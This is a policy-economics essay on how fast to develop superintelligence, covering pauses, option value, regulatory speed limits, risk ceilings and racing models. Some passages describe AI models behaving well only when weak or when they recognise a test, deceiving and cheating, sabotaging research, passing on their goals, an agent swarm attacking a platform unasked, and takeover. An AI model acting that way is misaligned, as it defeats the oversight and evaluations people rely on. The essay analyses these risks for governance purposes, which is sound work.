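People might also live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a reliable forecast that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. It might then be sensible to wait 50 years for a very safe system, because most people alive today would live to benefit from it. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal delay, but said it has been slow so far. He hoped that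 AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

The paper does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious omission when most of the benefit comes from medicine. A government that funded research on ageing, and allowed narrow AI systems to help with it, could reduce the number of deaths caused by delay without taking the risk of superintelligence. If the research failed, the government would have lost little beyond the money.

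### Consent to the risk

A surgeon needs the patient's permission, but a launch would put everyone on Earth at risk whether or not they agreed. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls it shockingly elitist that the paper doesn't discuss consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's permission would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

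Haggstrom also doubts that Bostrom's calculations reflect what people want. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would reject the question as absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to reply that they are confused about their own interests, and especially bad when that paternalism could kill everybody.

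Bostrom had answered a similar complaint from Kulveit by separating the analysis of a choice from the question of who should make it, just as a patient can consult a doctor's estimates and still make the final decision. Bostrom also expects the actual decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so it is useful to know which way to push them.

This is a fair defence of publishing the calculations, but it doesn't answer the objection to acting on them. An operation that is in a patient's interest is still wrong if the patient refuses it. The case for asking people is even stronger here, since those with ten years left and those with 60 would choose very different dates, and an average over both groups represents neither. A global majority could still impose the risk on a minority, as elected governments often do with smaller risks. But most voters would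 have accepted the risk for themselves, whereas a company's board would be imposing it without their consent. The Statement on Superintelligence similarly makes public support a condition for ending its proposed ban.

### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom also warns that even a pause of ideal length could fail. It could come so early that people saw no benefit and refused to pause again when it mattered. Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes if the rules exempted national security. Countries might cheat on an agreement or go to war over accusations of cheating. Enforcement could require a powerful control apparatus that pushed society towards totalitarianism. A compute overhang could make AI advance explosively once the pause ended.

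A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone intending it. Each time the launch date approached, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer. Bostrom thinks that competition would usually prevent this, but that a single dominant country or a global body might delay indefinitely.

Habryka and Kulveit object to the paper's ethics, but these practical warnings would stand even if their objections were right. However, Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of the failures is, and some are easier to prevent than others. For instance, inspectors can check whether large data centres are idle, but no treaty clause can ensure that people remain willing to pause a second time.

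Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors for safety work. This needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most, while the best pause in the 50% case above is 1.3 years, or about four years if the system could be ready immediately. So even the short pause he favours would usually need an agreement between rivals. He suggests the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors to verify it. They would have to negotiate most of that agreement before the system existed, because the talks could easily take longer than the pause.

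## Learning before an irreversible step

Bostrom's timing models treat a delay as time for researchers to make AI safer. A delay can be worthwhile even if the AI never becomes safer, because people may learn in the meantime whether it is dangerous. Learning this helps only if they can still change course.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of being safe and adding 10 points a year, and a 20% chance of being dangerous and subtracting 30 points a year. The government is planning for the next two years, and nobody can withdraw the technology once it is in use. A one-year study will reveal whether it is safe.

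Each year of use is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points on average, so adopting the technology at once is worth 4 points over the two years. Waiting for the study is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, because the government then adopts the technology only if it is safe. A government that forgot about the study would value waiting at only 2 points, the average value of second-year use, and would adopt the technology immediately. The 6 points that the study adds are the option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

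The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, identified this value in decisions about developing wild land. People who leave a valley wild can still build there later, but building destroys the wild valley permanently. Preserving the valley therefore has extra value if they may later learn how much it is worth, even if they are not risk-averse.

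Waiting is not always better. The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Case | Adopt at once | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 8 |
| The chance of danger is 10% | 12 | 9 |
| The study reveals nothing | 4 | 2 |
| The government can withdraw the technology after a bad first year | 10 | 8 |
| There is a 5% chance of a separate disaster costing 100 points, which only adopting at once would prevent | 4 | 3 |

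With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better only if the chance of danger is above one in seven. An unreliable study can still justify waiting if it would expose a dangerous technology more than a third of the time.

In 2006 Sunstein turned option value into a legal principle, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, officials should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing a harm later if the harm would be irreversible and they know little about its size or likelihood. This payment has a limit, unlike the sacrifices that maximin can require, because the option is worth no more than what people might gain from learning.

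Sunstein recognised that precautions can be irreversible too, since nobody gets back the money spent on them. A pause in AI can cause a graver irreversible loss if people die from disease or another catastrophe that AI would have prevented. Officials who want to justify a pause therefore have to say what they expect to learn during it and how soon, because the fact that building AI is irreversible isn't a sufficient reason by itself.

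### Learning by waiting

In the example, the government learned from a study while nobody used the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can also learn without anyone using the technology, just by letting time pass. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. They call it a disaster if the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Industries using the technology then suffer damage in proportion to its power, and some can't switch back.

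Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. Suppose the chance starts at 20%, and a harmful technology has a 5% chance each year of revealing itself. The estimate then falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. An industry should switch once

gain this year > *μλη* × lasting loss

where *μ* is the current estimate that the technology is harmful, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a harmful technology reveals itself, and *η* is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The lasting loss is the present value of everything the industry and the public would lose if it were stuck. As *μ* falls, the industries that would do least damage switch first. The others follow, slowly to begin with and then faster.

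In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the old technology grows by 2% a year and people discount the future by 4%. After a disaster, half of the industries using the new technology would be unable to abandon it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times their output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

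A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it does grows along with its power. A permanent stream of damage that starts at 1 a year and grows at a rate *g* has a present value of 1/(0.04 − *g*), which is about 71 at 2.6% growth and 500 at 3.8%. The benefits grow just as fast, but a short delay gives up only the next few years of them, whereas the damage continues forever if an industry can't stop using the technology.

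The result reverses if the damage is smaller than the technology's output. Faster growth then justifies faster adoption, because the technology is worth having in the long run even after a disaster. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so it can't handle the 10% or 30% growth considered by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner unless people discount the future much more heavily. For these reasons, 40 or 60 years should not be read as a timetable for AI. The more useful lesson is that AI's enormous potential is not in itself a reason to hurry if a mistake would be permanent and would do more damage the more powerful AI became.

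Companies switch too soon in this model because they ignore some of the damage to everyone else. Industries may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. The government can correct both mistakes by taxing each industry's use of the technology at a rate equal to the expected harm its companies ignore. A single tax rate for all industries delays adoption but can't change the order. If separate rates are impractical, the government can ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low enough, and let the others decide when to adopt it.

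Regulating AI by industry makes sense for disinformation but much less sense for loss of control, because an AI that escaped from a company's customer service department could be as dangerous as one that escaped from a weapons laboratory.

### Learning by use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn at the same speed whether everyone uses the new technology or nobody does. Some developers, however, believe that learning requires use. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who accepts that AI's risks are real but thinks "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

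In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) works out what follows if Altman is right. In his two-period model, the government chooses the share of the economy, *x*, that adopts AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period is also *x*, so the harm can't be discovered in time if no one adopts AI in the first.

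If the government in the earlier example can reverse adoption, adopting AI everywhere at once is worth 10 points, and it remains better than never adopting until the chance of danger reaches 40%. A single year of use brings a loss on average once that chance passes 25%, but the second year can make up for it because the government would continue only if AI proved safe. A government that put the chance at 35% would expect to lose 4 points in the first year and gain 6.5 in the second.

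If adoption is irreversible, it is often best to start on a smaller scale. With a 20% chance of danger, the expected value is

2(1 + *x*) + 6*x*(1 − *x*)

The first term is the average value of using AI, and the second is the value of learning in time. The second term is zero when *x* is 0, because nobody learns anything, and also when *x* is 1, because nobody can act on what they learn. The best choice is for two-thirds of the economy to adopt AI in the first year, which is worth about 4.7 points, compared with 4 for adopting everywhere and 2 for waiting.

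Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a short summary of this research, concludes that if people can learn only from real-world use, there is "no reason to delay". That conclusion is too strong, because even in the model, a slower start is better when adoption is irreversible. Gans also focuses mainly on harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which societies have faced before and can survive while they learn.

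A limited release lets people learn from use while exposing fewer of them to harm. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the chance of learning something from a test on *n* people is (*n*/*κ*)^*a*, where *κ* is the number needed to be certain and *a* is below 1. If *a* is 0.5, a test on 1% of *κ* has a 10% chance of being informative, and a test on 25% of *κ* has a 50% chance, so each additional tester raises the chance by less than the one before. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first either permits a full release or requires a limited one. After a limited release, it uses the results to decide whether the system may go on general sale.

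They prefer this to a tax on harm because a company that expects its system to do no harm also expects to pay little tax, and regulators can't observe what a company believes. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of a limited release. In April 2026, it gave restricted access to the Claude Mythos model before any wider deployment. A trial like this could well reveal that a model helps hackers or fraudsters, but it is less likely to reveal what the model would do if it had enough power to resist being withdrawn.

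### When the developer knows more than the regulator

Developers usually learn about a new system before regulators do, and they have reasons to withhold bad news. Regulators may not even know what kind of evidence the developers could have. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule that gives the best result if the developer learns in whatever way is worst for the regulator. This applies maximin to what the developer might learn, but both sides still share an initial estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful.

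In the model, the developer learns as it raises the level of development, and it can stop at any point but never go back. Given the same information, the developer would always want to go at least as far as the regulator would. The regulator can set a charge for each level of development but can't see what the developer has learned.

The best rule has a fixed tax for taking part, no tax on additional development, and a hard quota on development. The quota is the level *L*\* that, under the initial estimate, maximises the combined expected payoff of the developer and the public. The tax equals the developer's whole expected gain from reaching *L*\*.

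For example, suppose each step of development is worth 4 points to the developer and 4 to the public if the technology is beneficial. If it is harmful, the developer loses 2 points per step, but the public loses 4*l*² points over *l* steps. With an 80% chance that the technology is beneficial, the expected value of *l* steps is 2.8*l* for the developer and 3.2*l* − 0.8*l*² for the public. The sum is highest at four steps, so the quota is 4 and the tax is 11.2.

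The proof first assumes that the developer learns nothing. No rule can then give the regulator more than the highest combined payoff, because the developer would refuse to take part at a loss. The tax and quota achieve that maximum. Koh and Sanguanmoo then show that private learning can't lower the regulator's payoff. A developer that stops before the quota must have received bad news, and the regulator, which is more cautious, would also want to stop on hearing it. In the example, the developer stops if the chance that the technology is beneficial falls below one in three, and by then every further step harms the public on average. A developer that doesn't stop reaches the quota, as it would have without learning anything. Taxing each step would interfere with this, because a developer might stop to avoid the tax when going further would benefit everyone.

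The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where a developer is just confident enough to continue although a regulator with the same information would stop. This confidence can arise when a harmful technology has not yet produced the bad news that it eventually would. It can recur many times, and a constant tax on each step does not reliably prevent it. Without a limit on development, the public's expected loss can also be unlimited. Technologies that rarely fail but could do enormous damage are especially likely to encourage such confidence.

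The regulator counts tax revenue as compensation to the public. This feature of the rule is badly suited to existential risk, because no amount of revenue would be any use after extinction. In the example, the public would do best with a quota of 2. At the actual quota of 4, its expected benefit is zero apart from the tax. If the regulator gave each point of revenue only a tenth of the weight, the quota would fall to 2.

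When the regulator is also learning, the best quota changes with the regulator's own evidence. A developer's unsupported assurance that its system is safe should not raise the quota.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by use with learning by waiting, and leaves tax revenue out of the public's payoff. In each period the developer chooses the technology's scale, which cannot be smaller than in the previous period. A larger scale benefits the public if the technology is good and harms it if the technology is bad. The developer's payoff is an increasing convex function of the public's, so, relative to the public, it gives at least as much weight to gains as to losses. The developer also knows at least as much as the regulator.

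A speed limit is a cap on how far a technology may be scaled up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose at that date if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. The cap can change as evidence arrives, and the developer pays no charge for staying below it.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a technology can operate at a scale of 0, 1 or 10 for two years. As before, each unit is worth 10 points a year if the technology is safe and costs 30 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 20%. Operating at scale 1 for a year reveals which kind it is. The regulator's best plan is to start with this trial and expand to 10 if the result is good, which has an expected value of

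0.8 × (10 + 100) − 0.2 × (30 + 30) = 76

After a bad result, the scale stays at 1 because nobody can reduce it. Starting at 10 would be worth only 40. The cap is therefore 1 in the first year. In the second year, it rises to 10 after a good result and stays at 1 after a bad one.

Suppose the developer gains as much as the public from a safe technology but loses only 5 points per unit from a dangerous one. Without a cap, it would start at scale 10. With the cap, it starts at 1, so the public gets its 76 points. If the developer has privately learned beforehand that the technology is dangerous, it stays at 0 to avoid its own losses, and the public avoids losing 60 points. If it has learned that the technology is safe, it must still spend the first year at scale 1, so the public misses some benefits but does no worse than under the regulator's plan. A developer that always knew the truth in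 advance would raise the public's average to 88, even if it never shared its evidence.

The first theorem is that no other rule has a better worst case, whatever the developer learns and whichever convex payoff it has. The developer might know no more than the regulator, in which case no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan. The harder part of the proof is to show that the result under the cap is never worse than under that plan. A developer might stay below the cap because it has had bad news or wants to see whether bad news arrives before it takes an irreversible step. Since it cares less about losses than the public does, any slowdown worthwhile for the developer is also worthwhile for the public. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove this by working backwards from the last period.

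The second theorem is about whether a regulator that is not bound to the rule will keep to it. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another rule would be at least as good in every case and better in some. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst case.

To see why, suppose the regulator also promised 12 points to any developer that ran the first-year trial. The worst case for the public would still be 76. But a developer that privately knew the technology was dangerous would run the trial, because the 12 points would more than cover its loss of 10 over the two years. The public would lose 60 points it could have avoided losing. Cancelling the bonus could help the public and would never hurt it, so the regulator would want to cancel it. Koh and Sanguanmoo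 show that this applies to any rule that has the same guarantee but pays developers to move towards the cap. A tax on moving towards the cap fails because a developer with little to gain might abandon a safe technology.

This result is useful for governments that can't bind themselves, but it assumes the regulator's goals stay the same. A new government that cared more about growth before the next election could still raise the cap.

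The speed limit also works when people can reduce the danger over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model so that a bad technology may become good, for instance through safety research, though this is less likely at larger scales. The regulator plans for this possibility, and both theorems still hold.

### What the regulator has to know and control

Both of Koh and Sanguanmoo's papers protect officials who don't know what the developer knows, but they require an estimate of how likely the technology is to be dangerous. The cap can depend heavily on that estimate. In the two-year example, an official who put the chance of danger at 10% would allow a scale of 10 immediately, because this would be worth 120 points and the trial plan only 93, while an official who put it at 20% would allow a scale of 1. Published estimates for AI differ by far more than this, so officials need another way to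 agree on where the limit should start.

The regulator also has to measure scale and enforce the cap. Computing power is relatively easy to observe, but better algorithms can make an AI more capable without more computing power, so the danger could grow under a fixed cap. Capping the chance of catastrophe directly would avoid this problem, but regulators would have to estimate that chance. With either cap, a national regulator can't limit what developers do in other countries, and the models include only one developer.

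Another assumption is that developers are too eager to expand. This is plausible when the danger comes from AI itself, because a company would pay for only a small part of the damage. It is less plausible when AI's main benefit would be protection from some other catastrophe, because a company can't easily charge everyone it protects. Suppose a company received 5% of the public's gains and bore 10% of its losses. In the example, a year's use at scale 1 would bring the public an average gain of 2 points, but the company would lose an average of 0.2. The company would then hold back a technology that the public needed. A speed limit wouldn't make it expand faster, so the government would have to pay for the protection.

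### When the first clear evidence is the catastrophe

Moving gradually helps people learn only if a dangerous AI gives some warning before the irreversible step. Suppose the chance of danger is 20%, and a dangerous AI would reveal itself in a small trial with probability *q*. If the trial finds nothing wrong, the remaining chance of danger is

0.2(1 − *q*) / [0.2(1 − *q*) + 0.8]

| Chance that the trial would expose a dangerous AI (*q*) | Chance of danger after a clean trial |
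|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 0% | 20% |

An AI might behave well while it is weak, or when it recognises a test, and become dangerous only once it could successfully resist people. For such a system *q* would be close to zero, and the regulator would learn almost nothing from a trial that found no problems.

Years without a disaster can be uninformative about whether AI is dangerous. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, 40 years without a disaster reduce the estimated chance that a technology is harmful from 20% to 3%, because a harmful technology could have caused a disaster at any time. If AI can cause a catastrophe only after reaching a capability that no system yet has, the disaster rate *λ* is zero until then, and the estimate should stay at 20%.

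In 2023 an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the call now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. This experience is good evidence about those systems but much weaker evidence about systems that could take over research or resist being switched off. The weak optimism in their 2024 paper also arises from becoming more confident after every harmless step.

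Starting on a small scale may not limit the damage. Gans assumes that halving the number of users halves the harm, which is reasonable for misinformation or job losses. But one uncontrollable system could destroy civilisation even if it had few users.

Researchers can still learn without running the dangerous system. They can study how weaker models work internally, build small models with deliberate faults to see whether their tests detect the faults, and look for errors in the arguments that a design is safe. This is learning by waiting, but people have to do the work during the wait. Its value depends on whether it raises *q*, or reveals the danger in some other way, before developers reach a scale where catastrophe is possible. A cap below that scale can provide the time, though regulators would have to guess what that scale is and leave a wide margin for error.

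If the research can't reveal the danger but can reduce it, the case for waiting depends on safety progress, as in Bostrom's timing models. If it can do neither, waiting has no option value, because the government will eventually face the same gamble with no better information. It may still be right to refuse the gamble because extinction would be so bad.

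## Risk ceilings and limits on delay

A risk ceiling caps the probability of catastrophe that an AI developer may impose in each period, and lets the developer decide how to stay below it. This limits the danger directly, whereas a cap on computing power does so only indirectly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, gives the example of 1% a month for each company. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing", or deliberately slowing, automated AI development.

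### Turning a principle into a number

A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − *e*^(−0.12), or about 11%. Three companies at the limit would together impose a risk of about 30% a year, and ten companies about 70%.

Other industries have far stricter limits. The AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A month has about 730 hours, so the proposed AI ceiling of 1% a month is nearly 14,000 times as high, and an AI catastrophe could kill everyone instead of one planeload of people. For nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark for core damage of one in 10,000 per reactor per year. Over a year, the AI ceiling is over 1,100 times as high, although core damage need not kill anybody.

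The gap is wide because aviation regulators start from the risk that society will tolerate, whereas the AI Futures Project starts from what the United States could achieve alone. In its worked example, which Gan's model also uses, dangerous development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A ceiling might reduce that chance to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 40% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or about 0.95% a month for each of three companies over 18 months. Spread over 30 months, the monthly figure falls to 0.57%, so the 1% figure is lenient if the ceiling slows anyone down.

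A government could instead set its risk ceiling using the expected value rule. In Jones's model, with *γ* at 2, 10% growth and no medical gains, the highest acceptable risk was 4.9%. Dividing that evenly over 18 months and three companies gives each company about 0.09% a month, roughly a tenth of the figure in the AI Futures Project's example. Someone who gave full weight to future generations would usually want an even lower figure.

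### Four ways to slow the leading companies

The ceiling is the last and most demanding of the AI Futures Project's four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models.

Another option is to reserve minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Since safety and capability research are hard to tell apart, companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that secretly used the safety share to improve its models would then be paying for progress that its competitors could use for free.

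The government could also forbid companies to use their newest models for AI research, for instance by requiring them to wait nine months after training. This would delay any chance for an AI to sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research have little reason to object, because if they are right, the rule will hardly slow research.

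Inspectors can check compliance with these three rules fairly easily, but none of them measures danger. A company that caught its model trying to pass on its own goals could keep running the model and still obey a computing-power rule. Under a risk ceiling, it would have to withdraw the model or reduce the risk in some other way. A ceiling would also reward companies for choosing safer but less efficient designs, and let them go ahead when they had good evidence of safety.

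The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run ceiling would be best but sees several ways it could go wrong. Companies would press the assessors to find that their systems were safe. A government could use a subjective assessment to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a rule that sets the same share of computing power for everyone. A monthly limit also gives companies little reason to fund safety research that would help only years later.

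The think tank IFP would make any slowdown conditional. Under its proposal, analysts would set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources to other work, such as developing new applications. This avoids slowing down before it is necessary, but someone has to notice in time that a company has crossed the threshold.

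### Amodei's case for pacing

Anthropic's chief executive has also come to favour slowing down, and gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months.

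He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something relevant to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument gives a good explanation of what the time would be for, but it depends on how much a year of safety research would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

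The plan has three steps: independent evaluators with employee-like access to each company, limits agreed among companies and governments in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

Amodei proposes instead that the law require a wait before companies use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the wait would last 60 to 90 days, and a further rule would block the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept pace with their capabilities, like a speed limit that changes with the evidence. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines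 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January.

Fourteen days is about a twentieth of the nine months in the AI Futures Project's example. Anthropic describes its measures as experiments, so it could drop them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. These concerns are a reason to put the limits into law, but they do not make the limits wrong.

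According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, as long as the dangerous period in the AI Futures Project's example. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the prospects for legislation to improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist.

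### Whether a ceiling and a deadline are compatible

A government that slows its own companies usually wants to promise that the danger will stay below a ceiling and that the delay will not be long enough for a rival to take the lead. Gan uses a model of the same 18 months to work out when the government can keep both promises.

In the model, AI developers divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, and the total doubles every six months. The monthly hazard is

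[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)*Ḟ*] × *e*^(−*S*)

where *F* is the level of capability, *Ḟ* is how fast it is rising and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term is the state risk and the second is the transition risk. Safety knowledge lowers both, and each addition of 0.69 to *S* halves them. Most of the danger comes late, with three-quarters of the full-speed risk falling in the last three months.

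Gan sets the risk ceiling at 4.92% a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Gan also allows no level of capability to arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress halted.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, at which a catastrophe would occur after 11 days on average. This is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if developers devote all their computing power to safety, so they need at least 17.2 months. They have 30 months, 18 for development at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay.

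The two promises therefore look compatible, but only if safety research is productive enough. If it were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no policy could keep both. A government that can't rule this out shouldn't make both promises.

The 17.2 months also leave no computing power for building the AI. Gan therefore suggests spending the first year entirely on safety research and then following the original development path a year late. Computing power will have quadrupled by then, so capability research that would have taken half of the original supply will need only an eighth of the new one, leaving the rest for safety. This plan keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario.

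Under the plan, customers would lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. They would get nothing for the first 30 months, and no company could easily survive that long without outside money. If the government knew that safety research was as productive as assumed, a version that begins with 7.5 months of safety research would be enough, and the loss would fall to 4.1%. Good evidence about the productivity of safety research is therefore valuable even before the research makes anything safer.

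These numbers, like the rest of Gan's, are based on judgment rather than measurement. He chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, the AI Futures Project's guess for a ceiling. This implies that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later risk, an effect nobody has observed. Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from early models continues to protect people from later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, safety research would have to be more productive than he assumed for the plan to work.

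A lower estimate of the danger makes the same ceiling much easier to meet. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10%, the final model's hazard would be only about 4.4 times a ceiling of 4.92%, and the minimum safety work would fall to about six months.

A monthly ceiling guarantees little by itself. Developers who stayed exactly at 4.92% a month for 30 months would impose a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's plan achieves the 8% result only because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period. A government that wants civilisation to survive should therefore limit cumulative risk and use monthly ceilings, if at all, to divide that limit between months.

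### Uncertain delay or uncertain risk

Under a ceiling, the length of the delay depends on how well safety research works, because developers have to wait until the risk is below the limit. A fixed pause ends on a known date, but the remaining risk depends on what researchers learned. The table compares the two in Gan's scenario, with the full-speed risk held at 75%. The pause figures use Gan's formula for a one-year stop at the start, followed by development at the original pace.

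| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's assumption | Delay under the ceiling | Risk left by a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 months | 40% |
| Half | 25 months | 57% |
| A quarter | 52 months | 67% |

Gan compares this to the choice between regulating an industry through prices and regulating it through quantities, which Martin Weitzman analysed in 1974. The better rule depends on which mistake would do more harm. If a rival would overtake the country after a year and build the same AI with fewer precautions, a 52-month delay could be worse than useless. If there is no such rival, there is little reason to set a fixed date, which would require people to accept a 67% risk only because a year had passed.

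A ceiling can also slow development at the wrong time. It has no effect until the hazard reaches the limit, and by then dangerous models are already in use. Gan tested ten versions of how safety research might work, adjusting each rule to delay development by a year. Depending on the version, the ceiling's effect ranged from raising the chance of catastrophe by 24 percentage points to lowering it by 74. An early pause devoted to safety research lowered the chance in every version, by 21 to 68 points.

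The AI Futures Project takes the opposite view, arguing that time is most valuable late on, when the risk is highest and more intelligent AI can help with the research. Gan's calculations suggest that the timing matters less than it seems. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves, and half of what people learn early is lost, waiting until month 9 to begin a year's pause lowers the risk by only three points more than pausing immediately, so a government unsure about the best time loses little by starting early.

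A ceiling based only on the danger from AI leaves out the catastrophes AI might prevent. It also leaves out the people who die during the delay, whom Bostrom's stopping condition includes. If other existential risks amount to 0.1% a year, even a 52-month delay adds only about 0.4 percentage points of risk, so these risks are a weak argument against the ceiling. For anyone with a person-affecting view, deaths from disease are a much stronger argument. A ceiling also gives developers no reason to build protection against other threats, such as a pandemic.

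### Who could measure the hazard

The AI Futures Project would give several independent assessors the same access as employees, ask each to estimate the probability of catastrophe over a coming period, and take a weighted average. Opinions are so divided that the method of averaging could decide the result. If three assessors estimated the monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%, the company would have to slow down under the simple average of about 1.9% but could carry on under the median of 0.5%.

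A year without catastrophe would be only weak evidence about which assessor was right. A company that imposes a 1% risk of catastrophe every month has an 89% chance of getting through a year without one, and a company that imposes a 5% risk has a 54% chance. Such a year is therefore only 1.6 times as likely at the lower risk.

The evaluator METR comes closest to doing this job today. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In another review in November, METR said that the company's August risk report had understated how much its AI research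 was accelerating.

These reviews make a strong case for outside assessors, who found weaknesses that the company had not reported. They are less encouraging about a risk ceiling, because a rating of "low" is not a numerical estimate. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that an earlier METR report covering several companies made no quantitative estimates either, although the project's own scheme would need them. The argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause harm also fails as models improve, which is when a ceiling would start to restrict anyone.

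Assessors would also have to agree on what they were estimating. An AI takeover would probably happen in steps, and by the time a billion people had died, governments might have no power left to respond. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers an earlier sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre. This would make the forecasts somewhat easier to check, but setting a ceiling on the risk to civilisation would still require an estimate of how often losing control of a data centre leads to the loss of civilisation.

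### Competing companies

Competition affects how much risk companies take within any limit. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes a company more likely to build artificial general intelligence first, but leaves less for safety. When the same resources are split among more companies, more of the total goes into speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

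Above a critical market size, companies race even though building the AI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, for example, that the first company to succeed gains 10 points if its AI is safe, every company loses 100 if it is not, and the chance of disaster is 20%. Winning is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 points, while losing to an equally careless competitor is worth −20. Each company would prefer that nobody built the AI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather be first.

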